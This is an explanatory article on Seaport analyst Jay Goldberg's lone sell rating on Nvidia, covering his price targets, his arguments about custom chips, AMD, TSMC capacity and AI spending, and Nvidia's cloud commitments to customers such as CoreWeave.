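# Jay Goldberg's sell rating on Nvidia: the argument and the record

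## Who is Jay Goldberg, and what does his sell rating on Nvidia say?

Jay Goldberg is a senior analyst at Seaport Research Partners, an American equity research firm, where he covers semiconductors and electronics. On 30 April 2025 he began publishing research on Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, and advised investors to sell the stock. Almost every other analyst recommended buying it. In November 2026 his was still Wall Street's only sell rating on Nvidia.

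Goldberg is a sell-side analyst, meaning he works for a brokerage or research firm and publishes forecasts and advice for investors. (A buy-side analyst works for a fund, which keeps the research to itself.) The advice takes the form of a rating, which at most firms is some version of buy, hold or sell. It usually comes with a price target, the share price the analyst expects in about twelve months. Some firms use "outperform" and "underperform" to compare a stock with other stocks rather than to forecast a gain or a loss. Others use "buy" and "sell" to make much the same comparison.

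Sell ratings on large companies are rare, and the usual explanations concern the analyst's job more than the companies. Many brokerages belong to banks that want those companies' business when they issue shares or bonds. Analysts depend on executives for meetings and answers, and a sell rating can strain the relationship. Most clients own shares or are considering buying them, so advice to sell is useful to fewer of them. An analyst who is wrong alongside sixty colleagues also suffers less for it than one who is wrong alone. Sherwood News' *There's only one Wall Street analyst with a sell rating on Nvidia*, from mid-2025, describes analysts as a herd that tends to settle on "buy" for the biggest technology stocks. Sixty analysts can also agree because the company is doing well, so these incentives don't make the buy ratings on Nvidia wrong.

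Nvidia's main product is the AI accelerator, a chip built to do the arithmetic for training AI models and for running them, which is called inference. Its accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip it first sold for video games. Nvidia sells them with networking equipment and CUDA, a programming platform that makes software written for its chips hard to move to other companies' chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the chips. The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data centres, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which also design their own custom chips. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, data centres brought in $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue, according to a summary of a Goldman Sachs note on the Chinese financial site 金融界, *高盛维持英伟达买入评级 目标价220美元 第四财季收入指引1300亿美元* (2026). Goldberg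 does not dispute Nvidia's lead, and told Fortune that "its GPU is so superior that it has a near monopoly."

### Career and earlier view of Nvidia

Goldberg studied Chinese history at the University of California, Berkeley, and then spent almost ten years in China, where he keeps close ties to the electronics industry, according to the biography in The Wall Street Transcript's *Nvidia Capacity Limits Create Opening for AMD and Broadcom* (2026). After an MBA at the University of Chicago, he worked in investment banking and then at Deutsche Bank as a senior analyst of wireless and networking companies. He later moved into the chip industry, where he ran investor relations and corporate development at Peregrine Semiconductor and had a strategy role in Qualcomm's data centre group. He founded D2D Advisory, a consultancy for the electronics industry, and he writes the blog Digits to Dollars and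 co-hosts The Circuit, a podcast about the semiconductor business.

About a year before the sell rating, Goldberg wrote admiringly about Nvidia in *10 Things We Hate About Nvidia*, an essay for the technology site TechSpot. The title is a joke about a film. TechSpot credits the essay to Jonathan Goldberg of D2D Advisory and also posted it to its forum under the name Jay Goldberg. It is undated, but probably from the spring of 2024, because Goldberg mentions Intel's Gaudi 3 accelerator as a recent launch and Microsoft's first AI chip as a product of the year before. He said he had "a high degree of conviction" that Nvidia would go on leading in data centre chips for the foreseeable future, and that this was why he wanted to look for holes in the idea. Several readers complained in the comments that the essay read like an advertisement for Nvidia.

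The weaknesses he found already made up a good part of the later sell case. Goldberg considered the hyperscalers' own chips the most serious competition. He put Google's TPU far ahead of the others, and expected Meta and Microsoft to need a few more generations before theirs proved themselves. He was uneasy about what Nvidia calls AI factories, roughly a dozen independent data centre operators that rent out its GPUs. Nvidia had invested in many of them while also selling to them, and he thought they were likely to cause trouble "somewhere down the road". He also said that AI itself might stall, or become so efficient that the world would need fewer large clusters of GPUs. All of these concerns return after April 2025, when the independent operators are called neoclouds.

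In the essay, Goldberg worried about Nvidia's business model because the company sells complete systems and is at the far end of the supply chain, where a small dip in final demand can turn into a very large drop in orders. He said he was not forecasting such a reset any time soon. By October 2025 he was telling Bloomberg that "at some point the spending will stop" and that a reset would follow. His view of AMD also changed. In 2024 he thought it was good enough for a niche, but by November 2025 he saw it as a rival that was catching up in chips, complete racks and software.

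Later coverage mostly omits the other weaknesses. One was the chance that a new version of Ethernet, the common networking standard, would erode the advantage Nvidia gets from InfiniBand, its own fast networking technology. Another was customers' reluctance to build on Nvidia's growing collection of ready-made models and software services. The essay also gave a paragraph to startups such as Groq, though he judged that Groq's chips suited only some inference work. He was close to dismissive of CUDA's challengers. He would ask the promoters of each alternative how many chips supported it, and planned to revisit his view once the answer got "past an awkward silence".

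The essay doesn't discuss Nvidia's share price. Goldberg was writing as a consultant about whether Nvidia would keep its position, and a company can keep its position while its stock does badly because investors had expected even more. So the essay and the rating can be consistent. Still, he had clearly become more pessimistic about AI in between. In 2024 he thought AI would probably go further, and by October 2025 he was comparing the boom with the dot-com bubble. If he has publicly explained the change, the press coverage of his rating did not report it.

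### The note of 30 April 2025

Goldberg set a price target of $100 in his opening note. That was about 8% below Nvidia's close of $109.20 the day before, and the shares fell around 3% that Wednesday, as Ashraf reported in *Nvidia Gets A Rare 'Sell' Rating On Wall Street*. His target was the lowest any analyst had on the stock, according to TipRanks' *'Time to Wave Bye-Bye,' Says Analyst About Nvidia Stock* (2025). The other analysts' targets averaged $164.29.

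Goldberg wrote that Nvidia was one of the leading beneficiaries of AI spending, but that its prospects were "well understood and largely priced into the stock", which left more room for bad surprises than for good ones. The risks he listed were geopolitics, supply chain mistakes, delays in installing systems, closer scrutiny of AI budgets by customers, and the hyperscalers' work on their own chips. In a document he shared with Sherwood News that summer, he wrote more about the difficulty of installation, saying that Nvidia's systems need more complicated cooling and configuration than a traditional data centre. He also expected AI budgets to slow in 2026. He listed "unforeseen advances" in AI that would set off another surge in demand as a risk to his own case.

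"AI may do well this year," Goldberg wrote, "but NVDA is likely to underperform relative to peers." His sell rating was therefore a claim about relative performance. If Nvidia rose by 30% while comparable chip stocks rose by 60%, he would have been right, even though anyone who had shorted Nvidia (bet on a fall in its price) would have lost money. *Set a target price of $100!* (2025), an account of a Bloomberg interview by the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, reports that Goldberg was not suggesting that anyone short the stock. By "sell" he meant that it would lag behind companies such as Broadcom, AMD and Qualcomm, where he used to work. His favourite chip stock was Broadcom, which helps hyperscalers design their custom chips. In *The only analyst on Wall Street who has a 'sell' on Nvidia*, he told Sternlicht (2025) that the market was "very much a contest between Nvidia and Broadcom".

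But a price target is an absolute number, and $100 was below the market price. The note therefore made two predictions, and one could prove right while the other proved wrong. Much of the press reported only the one about the price. By August 2025 the stock had risen so far that the $100 target implied a loss of up to 45%, and Invezz (2025) presented it as a warning of a "massive crash". Goldberg had forecast a mild decline in April, and it became a drastic one mainly because he left the target unchanged while the shares rose. He can fairly be criticized for that, since an analyst is free to revise a target at any time, but the 45% figure is a poor guide to how large a fall he expected when he set the target.

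### The rating and the targets since then

Goldberg has not changed his rating. After Nvidia reported results on 19 November 2025, he told Axios, "It was a good quarter, I give them full credit for that" (*Nvidia results impress even the Wall Street bear*, 2025), but he kept the sell because he doubted how long customers could go on spending so much. By then he had raised his target to $140. The earliest report of the new target, Shanthi M's *Is Nvidia's Lone Bear Vindicated?* (2025), appeared on 21 November and gives the rating as "Underperform", which fits the relative claim better. Wallstreetcn still gave the target as $100 on 26 October, so he raised it between those dates. The results most likely prompted the increase, though that is a guess.

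Around 1 December he repeated the rating and the $140 target, this time emphasizing Nvidia's financial commitments to its own customers (Asianet Newsable; Ahmed, 2025, *Seaport Global Maintains Sell on NVIDIA (NVDA), Citing TPU Competition*). (The press also calls his firm Seaport Global Securities.) He raised the target to $180 after the results of May 2026. Osipov, in *Nvidia fell after the report for the fourth straight time*, quotes him as saying that Nvidia "continues to execute its strategy well" but had not secured enough of TSMC's manufacturing capacity, and so was missing out on revenue. This differs from his complaint about slowing budgets, since a company that cannot make enough chips to meet demand doesn't, for the moment, have a problem with demand.

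| Date | Target | Share price at the time | Target against price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2025 | $100 (first target) | $109.20 | 8% below | Ashraf |
| 28 May 2025 | $100 | about $136 | 26% below | Sternlicht |
| 28 August 2025 | $100 | about $180 (implied) | up to 45% below | Invezz |
| 26 October 2025 | $100 | about $186 (implied) | 46% below | Wallstreetcn |
| By 21 November 2025 | $140 (raised) | not given | not given | M |
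| About 1 December 2025 | $140 | $177 | 21% below | Asianet Newsable |
| May 2026 | $180 (raised) | $219.50 | 18% below | Osipov |

No new target has been reported since, either after Nvidia's August 2026 results or after those of 17 November, so $180 is the last known figure. Goldberg may have changed it in a note that journalists did not cover. Nvidia closed at $156.14 just before the November results, according to The Bull's *Nvidia Shares Catch A Bid, As Earnings Beat-and-Raise Clears First Hurdle* (2026), so reaching $180 would be a gain of about 15%. If Goldberg has not changed the target, either his sell rating is a relative call or the target is out of date.

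Goldberg was still publishing on Nvidia while its board was investigating chief executive Jensen Huang. MarketWatch's *Even Wall Street's lone Nvidia bear says forcing out CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) described a note on 10 November in which he wrote that losing Huang over the affair "would be a mistake for everyone involved". He saw nobody who could readily replace Huang.

### How alone he is

Every count of ratings since the summer of 2025 shows a single sell, but almost all the other figures differ because each data provider follows its own list of analysts. At the time of the first note, Koyfin tracked 62 analysts, of whom 55 rated Nvidia a buy or strong buy and seven a hold. Goldberg was apparently not yet among them. Bloomberg's list is longer. On 10 July, Fortune (2025) cited Bloomberg figures of 79 analysts, with 69 buys, 11 holds and one sell. Those ratings add up to 81, so at least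 one of the figures is wrong. By late October, Bloomberg had 80 analysts, with 73 buys, six holds and Goldberg's sell. On 18 November, Axios' *Wall Street wants you to keep questioning Nvidia* (2025) again reported more than 70 buys and one sell on Bloomberg's list.

A year later the ratings were much the same. Thoelcke (2026), in *Only One Analyst Rates Nvidia a Sell*, reported 59 buys, two holds and one sell among 62 analysts on 9 November 2026. MarketWatch reported 73 analysts the next day, also with one sell. The totals differ between articles mostly because journalists use lists from different sources.

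Goldberg may also be less isolated than published ratings make him look. He said he had expected to fight big institutional clients "tooth and nail" over the call, but that most of them quietly agreed with him, as Wilkins reported in *Wall Street Analyst Warns That Nvidia Is Facing Serious Trouble*. This is only his account, and clients have reasons to be polite. Public filings give it a little support. Of 24 large investors whose holdings Thoelcke looked at for the end of June 2026, 12 had cut their stakes in Nvidia and six had added to them, although funds also trim holdings that have grown too large. Some analysts became more cautious in November 2026 as well. Aletheia Capital went from buy to hold during the investigation of Huang. Stacy Rasgon of the research firm Bernstein, who had covered the stock through its whole rise, dropped his buy rating when Huang briefly left the company,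 as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Bernstein's Stacy Rasgon Downgrades Nvidia After Jensen Huang's Exit* (2026). Rasgon cited Nvidia's dependence on Huang and the open government investigations, but he also thought that Broadcom and AMD were taking real market share.

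## Why does he expect customers and rivals to take business from Nvidia?

Goldberg's competitive argument starts with the few hyperscalers that account for about half of Nvidia's sales. Nvidia's prices leave it a gross margin of about 75%, so buyers of that size can save money by designing their own chips, as Google and Amazon already do. Other customers can buy competing GPUs from AMD. TSMC manufactures chips for Nvidia, AMD and Google, so a rival that gets more of TSMC's capacity can fill orders that Nvidia cannot.

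### How much depends on a few customers

Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion, or 52%, of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a regulatory filing. Nvidia must also disclose any customer that accounts for at least 10% of its revenue, but it doesn't have to name the customer, and those figures are harder to interpret.

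In its filing for the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) disclosed one such customer, at 16% of revenue. A year earlier there were two, at 23% and 16%, so on this measure Nvidia depended much less on its biggest buyers. But over the first half of the financial year, three such customers made up 44% of revenue (16%, 15% and 13%), compared with 35% from two in the same half of the previous year. The two sets of figures differ because large orders arrive unevenly. At least one customer must have fallen from about a fifth of revenue or more in the April quarter to under a tenth in the July quarter.

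All of these are direct customers, meaning companies that buy from Nvidia itself. They include distributors and server manufacturers as well as cloud companies, so the 16% customer might not be a hyperscaler. Customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for 28% of revenue in the July quarter. A Taiwanese manufacturer may build servers for several hyperscalers, and one hyperscaler may order through several manufacturers, so the hyperscale total is a better measure of the dependence that worries Goldberg.

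Dave Novosel, an analyst at the research firm Gimme Credit, told Fortune (2025) that Nvidia's customer concentration was a "significant risk", but that these customers had plenty of cash and would probably spend lavishly on data centres for the next couple of years. This eases the worry that they will run out of money. It is less reassuring about whether they will keep buying from Nvidia, since they can also afford their own chip design teams.

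### When it pays to design a chip

At a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia spends about $25 on making a product for every $100 the customer pays. A hyperscaler that designs its own chip can hope to save some of the other $75, but not all of it, because it has to pay engineers, write software and usually hire a partner such as Broadcom, which also wants a profit.

A company that designs its own chip pays roughly the same design cost however many it makes, while its total saving grows with each chip. Suppose, with invented figures, that the design costs $500 million and each chip saves $10,000 compared with buying from Nvidia. The company breaks even at 50,000 chips. If it needs only 10,000, it loses $400 million, and if it needs 500,000, it saves $4.5 billion after paying for the design. So the argument applies to companies that fill whole data centres with accelerators, and hardly at all to a bank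 or a university.

Another $500 million for software would double the break-even point to 100,000 chips. So would a $5,000 price cut by Nvidia, because it would halve the saving. Nvidia has room for such cuts, so custom chips could hurt its profits even if customers installed few of them and used them mainly to bargain for lower prices. Its gross margin shows little sign of this so far. Nvidia reported 74.8% for the October quarter, slightly more than a year before, although it expected 71% to 72% for the next quarter.

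A common objection to custom chips is that they go out of date. Design, manufacture and installation can take two or three years, and by then AI researchers may want to run something quite different. Nvidia also releases a new architecture every year, so a chip designed to beat today's GPU may have to compete with one that is two generations newer. Customers adopt the new products quickly. Vera Rubin, the 2026 generation, brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). But Nvidia warns investors that the complexity of these yearly transitions has caused production delays and may do so again.

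Google's experience suggests that obsolescence is a smaller danger than it sounds. In a paper on the history of the TPU, quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The ASIC-GPU Standoff*, Google's engineers wrote that the founding principles of the second TPU had lasted, and that later generations got faster and larger without changing the underlying design. The engineers are not neutral, but Google has kept using the chips for its most demanding work.

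A newer case is OpenAI, which developed its first chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom and the hardware manufacturer Celestica. The chip is for inference. OpenAI says it went from initial design to tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the manufacturer, in nine months, and that its own AI models sped up part of the work. It planned to start installing the chips by the end of 2026. OpenAI's performance claims come from early tests, and one project doesn't establish a trend. Still, if other companies can work at that speed, the objection about obsolescence is much weaker, and the design cost in the example above would probably fall too.

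### Google, Amazon and Broadcom

Google's TPU is the strongest evidence that a customer can do without Nvidia for its own most important work. Google trained Gemini 3, its leading model of late 2025, on TPUs. Until then it was easier to argue that custom chips were fine for inference, where the task is narrow and repetitive, and that the hardest training runs would stay on GPUs. (Google had trained earlier Gemini models on TPUs as well, but Gemini 3 was the one that investors noticed.)

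Goldberg's language also became stronger. His first note listed custom chips as one risk among others. In April 2026 he said on the American radio programme Marketplace Morning Report that they had the potential to "entirely disrupt Nvidia", and called this "a pretty significant risk", but he gave no probability. South's *Wall Street Analyst Warns Hyperscaler Custom Chips Pose ‘Significant Risk’* also quotes Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, from the same broadcast. Miller thought that hyperscalers wanted to depend less on Nvidia and to have chips specialized for their own needs. A company might therefore build its own chip even when the saving is small.

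Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in the spring of 2026 that its chip business had passed a revenue run rate of $20 billion a year and was growing at triple-digit rates. That is about $5 billion a quarter, or 7% of the revenue of Nvidia's data centre business in the quarter to April. The comparison is rough. Some of the $20 billion may come from the general-purpose processors Amazon also designs, rather than from Trainium. On the other hand, Amazon mostly rents out its chips, so it receives the revenue from each one over several years, while Nvidia usually records a sale all at once.

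Google's figures are less useful for measuring TPU sales because Google Cloud also rents out Nvidia's GPUs and sells storage and software. Its revenue was $20 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up 63%, and South writes that TPUs serve much of its $460 billion backlog of orders.

Goldberg prefers Broadcom because it can profit from several of these projects at once. He told Sternlicht in May 2025 that Broadcom's side of the contest with Nvidia was "not fully priced-in or well-understood by the Street". Broadcom's later guidance supports his view of the size of the business. The company expects data centre revenue of $115 billion in 2027 and $230 billion in 2028, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s summary of a podcast interview with Rasgon. The 2027 figure is only slightly more than Nvidia's data centre revenue for the October 2026 quarter alone. But Nvidia's data centre revenue would have to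 double in 2028 to match Broadcom's growth rate.

Comparing Broadcom's revenue with Nvidia's also understates how much computing has moved to custom chips. If a hyperscaler pays $20,000 for a custom chip that does the work of a $30,000 GPU (invented prices again), every $1 billion it pays Broadcom replaces $1.5 billion of spending on Nvidia.

### CUDA and the smaller customers

Defenders of Nvidia usually point to CUDA, its software platform. Developers have built AI programs on it for well over a decade, and a program rewritten for another chip may run more slowly. Nvidia reported in its fiscal 2026 annual report that more than half of its engineers work on software. Customers can also rent Nvidia's chips from almost any cloud provider. In a May 2026 results announcement, Huang called Nvidia "the only platform that runs in every cloud" (Nvidia, 2026). He also said it powers every frontier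 model, which is an exaggeration because Google trained Gemini 3 on its own chips.

This protection is weakest with the largest customers. A hyperscaler or a leading AI lab runs a few models on a very large number of chips, so it can afford to have engineers rewrite the kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on a chip. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Huang whether Nvidia could keep its margins if most of its customers could do this. Huang replied that Nvidia assigns an "insane" number of its own engineers to the AI labs, because nobody knows the chips better. He compared the GPUs to Formula 1 cars, which most people could drive at a moderate speed but few could push to the limit. This help is a good reason for a lab to stay with Nvidia, but it is a service, and the lab can weigh its value against the savings from a cheaper chip.

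MBI Deep Dives, an investment newsletter, doubts that CUDA will keep customers so firmly tied to Nvidia in the long run. If AI models become able to write efficient code for any chip, a platform that makes chips easier for humans to program will be worth less. The newsletter still expects Nvidia to be fine in the near term because of its control over the supply chain.

The software argument is much stronger for smaller customers, and Bank of America relied on a version of it in May 2026. Osipov reports that the bank's analysts noted that Nvidia's data centre revenue was split about evenly between hyperscalers and other customers. They expected the second group to grow faster and thought Nvidia had close to a monopoly in it. This group includes ordinary companies, industrial firms and independent AI clouds, some of which serve governments that want control over their own computing (often called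 sovereign customers). Many of these customers need a complete system with software and support, which in the bank's view custom chips from Google or Amazon cannot provide.

The revenue figures in Nvidia's *Q227 Revenue by Market Platform Slides*, together with those for October 2026 from secwatch.observer, mostly support that forecast.

| Quarter ended | Hyperscalers | Other data centre customers | Hyperscalers' share of data centre revenue |
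|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $35.1 billion | $16.1 billion | 69% |
| January 2026 | $42.2 billion | $20.1 billion | 68% |
| April 2026 | $43.1 billion | $32.2 billion | 57% |
| July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 55% |
| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 56% |

Nvidia's sales to customers other than hyperscalers almost tripled in a year, while its sales to hyperscalers rose by 71%. But in the most recent quarter, sales to hyperscalers grew a little faster, by 23% compared with 18% for other customers.

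There are two reasons to be careful with Bank of America's argument. First, Google and Amazon have started to offer their custom chips to outside customers. Second, "other data centre customers" includes AI clouds, some with financial support from Nvidia, that rent GPUs to AI labs. Those labs are quite capable of using other chips. A rise in revenue from this category doesn't necessarily mean that thousands of ordinary companies have adopted Nvidia's systems.

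Nvidia is also trying to keep its customer base broad by releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. MBI Deep Dives interprets this as a defence against the AI labs. If one or two labs came to dominate AI, they could press Nvidia for lower prices. Free models let many more companies run AI themselves, and Nvidia hopes they will do so on its chips.

### AMD and compute per dollar

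AMD's challenge is different because it sells GPUs to anyone, and the customer doesn't have to design anything. Goldberg's argument is about compute per dollar, the amount of arithmetic a customer gets for its money. AMD can win on this measure without the better chip if its price is low enough. If, hypothetically, AMD's chip had 70% of the performance of Nvidia's at 60% of the price, each dollar spent on AMD would buy about 17% more compute (0.70 / 0.60 ≈ 1.17).

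That figure covers only the chip. Each chip also needs electricity, cooling, building space, networking and engineers to adapt the software, and a slower chip may need as much of these as a faster one. If these other costs are the same for both chips, AMD's advantage disappears when they reach a third of the price of Nvidia's chip. At prices of $30,000 for Nvidia's chip and $18,000 for AMD's, that limit is $10,000. Nvidia's chip then costs $40,000 in total and AMD's costs $28,000 for 70% of the work, so the cost per unit of work is the same. If the other costs are higher than $10,000, Nvidia's chip is cheaper per unit of work. A data centre with a fixed supply of electricity has another reason to choose the faster chip if both draw similar power.

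Goldberg's case depends a good deal on AMD also improving its complete racks and software, where he thought it was catching up by November 2025. Customers have bought more from AMD since then. In November 2026, 24/7 Wall St. reported that AMD's GPU sales were on course to nearly triple, to the low $40 billions. That is still only about two fifths of the revenue Nvidia's data centre business took in during a single quarter.

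### Competing for TSMC's capacity

In May 2026, Goldberg complained about Nvidia's shortage of TSMC capacity and said AMD seemed to have obtained extra capacity that smartphone makers did not need that year, according to Osipov. He thought this gave AMD and Google an opening to win orders. He attributed the shortage to Nvidia's size, since the company now depended on many things outside its control.

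He had told Sternlicht something similar a year earlier, in May 2025, when he believed that TSMC had reached the limit of its capacity to produce Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's quarterly revenue has since grown from $44 billion to $116 billion. More expensive products account for some of that, but TSMC could hardly have supported so much growth if it had already been at its limit.

The 2026 version is more careful because it concerns what Nvidia could have sold with more chips. Nvidia's revenue grew by 42% in the two quarters after his note, so supply was increasing quickly, though it may still have fallen short of demand. Nvidia has also been securing more supply. Its supply commitments, the amounts it has promised to pay suppliers, were $95 billion in the figures South cited in the spring. They rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the October quarter, according to secwatch.observer. These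 commitments cover more than TSMC and would become a burden if demand fell, but they make the opening Goldberg described less likely to last long.

Capacity matters to his preference for Broadcom too. MBI Deep Dives relays an interview in which a Google employee said that Broadcom and similar design partners were now valuable mainly for the TSMC and memory supply they had reserved early. Without that advantage, the employee thought, hyperscalers would do all of the joint design work themselves, and in future they would deal with TSMC directly. This is one unnamed person's opinion, but if it is right, hyperscalers could eventually cut out Broadcom for the same reason they are trying to buy less from Nvidia. Custom chips could then succeed as Goldberg expects without Broadcom profiting from them.

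### Market share and sales

There is fairly good evidence that Nvidia is losing market share. AMD's GPU sales are nearly tripling, while Nvidia's data centre revenue grew by 110% in the year to October 2026. Amazon's chip business was growing by at least 100% a year in early 2026, when Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers were up 93%. Differences in accounting could explain the gap in growth between Amazon and Nvidia, but the gap between AMD and Nvidia is too large for that. Broadcom's guidance implies that custom chips will take more of the market in 2028, unless Nvidia doubles its sales as well.

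There is no sign that Nvidia's sales are falling. Hyperscalers have increased their spending with Nvidia every quarter since early 2024, when it was $10.9 billion a quarter. Growth slowed to 2% in the April 2026 quarter, its lowest rate in that period, and then picked up again. Google has the best alternative to Nvidia's chips but is still a customer, and Google Cloud was among the first to receive Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems.

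A company can lose market share and still sell more if the market grows fast enough. Suppose customers spend $500 billion a year on accelerators and Nvidia has 80% of the market, or $400 billion. If the market doubles and Nvidia's share drops to 60%, its sales rise to $600 billion. They would fall only if its share went below 40%. If the market doesn't grow at all, the same drop in share reduces Nvidia's sales by $100 billion a year.

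Rasgon said on the Marketplace broadcast that he didn't "really care who's winning or losing right now" because AI agents had raised demand so far that every credible chipmaker could sell whatever it made. Under those conditions, many of the TPUs that Google installs add to the GPUs it buys and take little business from Nvidia. By November, Rasgon was treating the growth of Broadcom and AMD as a real loss of share for Nvidia. The two views are compatible, since customers who add other chips during a shortage will have a choice of supplier when it ends. How much business Nvidia loses to competitors will therefore depend largely on how long AI spending keeps growing.

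## Why does he think Nvidia's share price is too high?

Goldberg also has reasons for his rating that don't depend on competition from AMD and Google. In 2025 he argued that investors already expected most of what could go well at Nvidia, and that AI spending would soon slow. He also thought Nvidia was paying for part of the demand for its own products.

### Sold-out chips

By October 2025, investors generally believed that Nvidia had sold all the AI chips it could make, and Goldberg asked what could push the share price higher. "There aren't many drivers for upside," he told Bloomberg, according to Wallstreetcn. If a company already sells everything it makes, extra demand only adds to its backlog, while a delayed product still reduces its revenue. Goldberg was also unsure where the electricity for all the new data centres would come from.

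This argument depends on supply being roughly fixed, which it wasn't. Huang said "cloud GPUs are sold out" when Nvidia reported revenue of $57.0 billion for the quarter in November 2025, yet a year later quarterly revenue had doubled. A shortage of electricity limits the number of gigawatts of data centre capacity, but Nvidia can still raise its revenue from each one. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 26 August, chief financial officer Colette Kress said that each gigawatt had been worth about $18 billion to Nvidia two chip generations earlier and was worth $40 billion with Vera Rubin.

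Earlier published forecasts did not include all of this growth. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 Nvidia's executives cited "visibility" into $500 billion of spending on its most advanced chips over the next 14 months. On the August 2026 call, Rasgon estimated that Nvidia's new forecast added about $200 billion to its previous outlook, which he described as $1 trillion over three years. The new forecast was for revenue to grow by about 70% in fiscal 2028, and Kress said it would have been higher with more supply. According to Thoelcke, analysts raised their average forecast of fiscal 2028 earnings by 24%, from $12.81 to $15.91 a share, in the ninety days before 9 November.

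Investors may have expected more than the analysts forecast. In Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*, a graphics industry analyst observes that for a year Nvidia had beaten expectations and its shares had fallen after each report. This fits Goldberg's claim that the good news was already in the price. It doesn't support his reason for expecting more bad surprises than good ones, because the surprises in Nvidia's results were mostly good.

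### The forecast of a slowdown

According to Sherwood News, Goldberg expected AI budgets to slow in 2026 because many of Nvidia's customers were still looking for returns on what they had already spent. In a note after the August 2025 results, quoted in Invezz's *Nvidia stock*, he wrote that "few companies have found ways to drive revenue from AI beyond coding tools". He thought AI spending had become too large for sales to programmers to justify, and that the industry needed uses with a much larger audience.

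Goldberg compares Nvidia with Cisco. Around 2000, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to build networks for internet traffic that took years to arrive, and Cisco sold them much of the equipment. When they cut back, Cisco's annual sales fell by about 15%, but its shares lost more than 80% of their value and did not pass their 2000 peak until December 2025. The internet became as important as its promoters had said, so Goldberg's argument could hold even if AI proves useful, as long as the revenue from it arrives a few years after the spending.

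Moon Surana, a portfolio manager at Harding Loevner, replied in October 2025 that there was no overcapacity and that no GPUs were idle. The telecoms boom, by contrast, left a great deal of fibre unused. Kress also said in August 2026 that customers were fully using Nvidia's chips in every cloud. But heavy use doesn't show that customers can keep paying for the chips indefinitely. Kress said that venture capital funds had put more than $400 billion into AI in the first half of 2026, and that about 70% of such funding goes on computing. A startup that rents GPUs with its investors' money keeps them busy whether or not it ever makes a profit.

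The forecast of a slowdown in 2026 was wrong. Wallstreetcn put the 2025 capital expenditure of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at nearly $400 billion. Kress expected the top five hyperscalers, presumably the same companies, to spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. Growth would slow from about 100% in 2026 to 63% in 2027, still far from the point at which "spending will stop".

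The AI labs' results are more mixed. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). OpenAI's nearly tripled to $10 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). So Goldberg underestimated how quickly AI companies would find paying customers. He may have been closer to right about who they would be, since coding tools are a large part of Anthropic's business.

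OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter, so it spent more than two dollars for every dollar it took in. Anthropic came much closer to breaking even, with an operating loss of $567 million. (Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes.) But Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Both labs need to keep growing quickly to pay for what they have ordered, but Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) that OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly flat in October and November.

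Nvidia's revenue also gives some evidence of how far AI has spread to ordinary companies. Over the year to July 2026, Nvidia took in $8 billion from systems that automotive companies installed on their own premises, and $7 billion from financial services, manufacturing and health care combined. Together these sales made up about 5% of its data centre revenue. Ordinary companies' true share is higher because many rent their computing from a cloud, but Nvidia still depends on a fairly small group of technology companies.

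Goldberg also said in December 2025 that customers were finding Nvidia harder to afford. Huang's later figures are consistent with this. He told analysts in August 2026 that a gigawatt of data centre capacity cost about $60 billion to build, up from perhaps $30 billion five years earlier. Nvidia says each new generation of its hardware does far more work, so the cost of a given amount of AI can fall even as the cost of building a data centre doubles. But customers still have to raise the money up front. Kress said the leading labs were growing faster than "their balance sheets and credit profiles can support", and Nvidia has increasingly helped them raise money.

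### CoreWeave and the hidden discount

In September 2025 CoreWeave, one of the neoclouds that rent out Nvidia's GPUs, disclosed an agreement with Nvidia with an initial value of $6.3 billion. Until April 2032, Nvidia must buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to other customers. Nvidia also owns shares in CoreWeave. Goldberg thinks such arrangements amount to a discount.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a neocloud buys $1 billion of GPUs and Nvidia promises to rent up to $200 million of unsold capacity. If the neocloud finds enough customers, Nvidia pays nothing. If it doesn't, Nvidia may pay the neocloud $200 million for computing that Nvidia has little use for, which would lower the net cost of the chips to $800 million. If, at the time of the sale, there is a one in four chance that Nvidia will pay the full amount, the promise is worth about $50 million to the neocloud,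 much like a 5% discount.

An ordinary discount would reduce Nvidia's revenue immediately. Under the agreement, Nvidia can record the full sale now and treat any later rent as an expense. American accounting rules allow this if the seller gets a distinct service in return at a fair price. Nvidia uses a lot of computing for its own research, so some of the rent would pay for something it needs. But the neocloud is most likely to have spare capacity when demand for AI computing is weak, so Nvidia would be paying rent while its own sales were falling.

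Goldberg applied the same reasoning to Nvidia's wider cloud commitments in his note of 30 November 2025. Nvidia had committed to spend $26 billion on cloud services as of October, and described this as support for its research and for DGX Cloud, its own cloud offering. Goldberg thought it worked more like a set of rebates, with Nvidia agreeing to take its customers' excess capacity, according to Asianet Newsable. This was a large part of what he meant by "opaque accounting". He did not allege fraud, and said that the speculation then circulating online about Nvidia's accounts was not evidence of wrongdoing. (Asianet Newsable calls the $26 billion "prepaid", but these were promises of future spending.)

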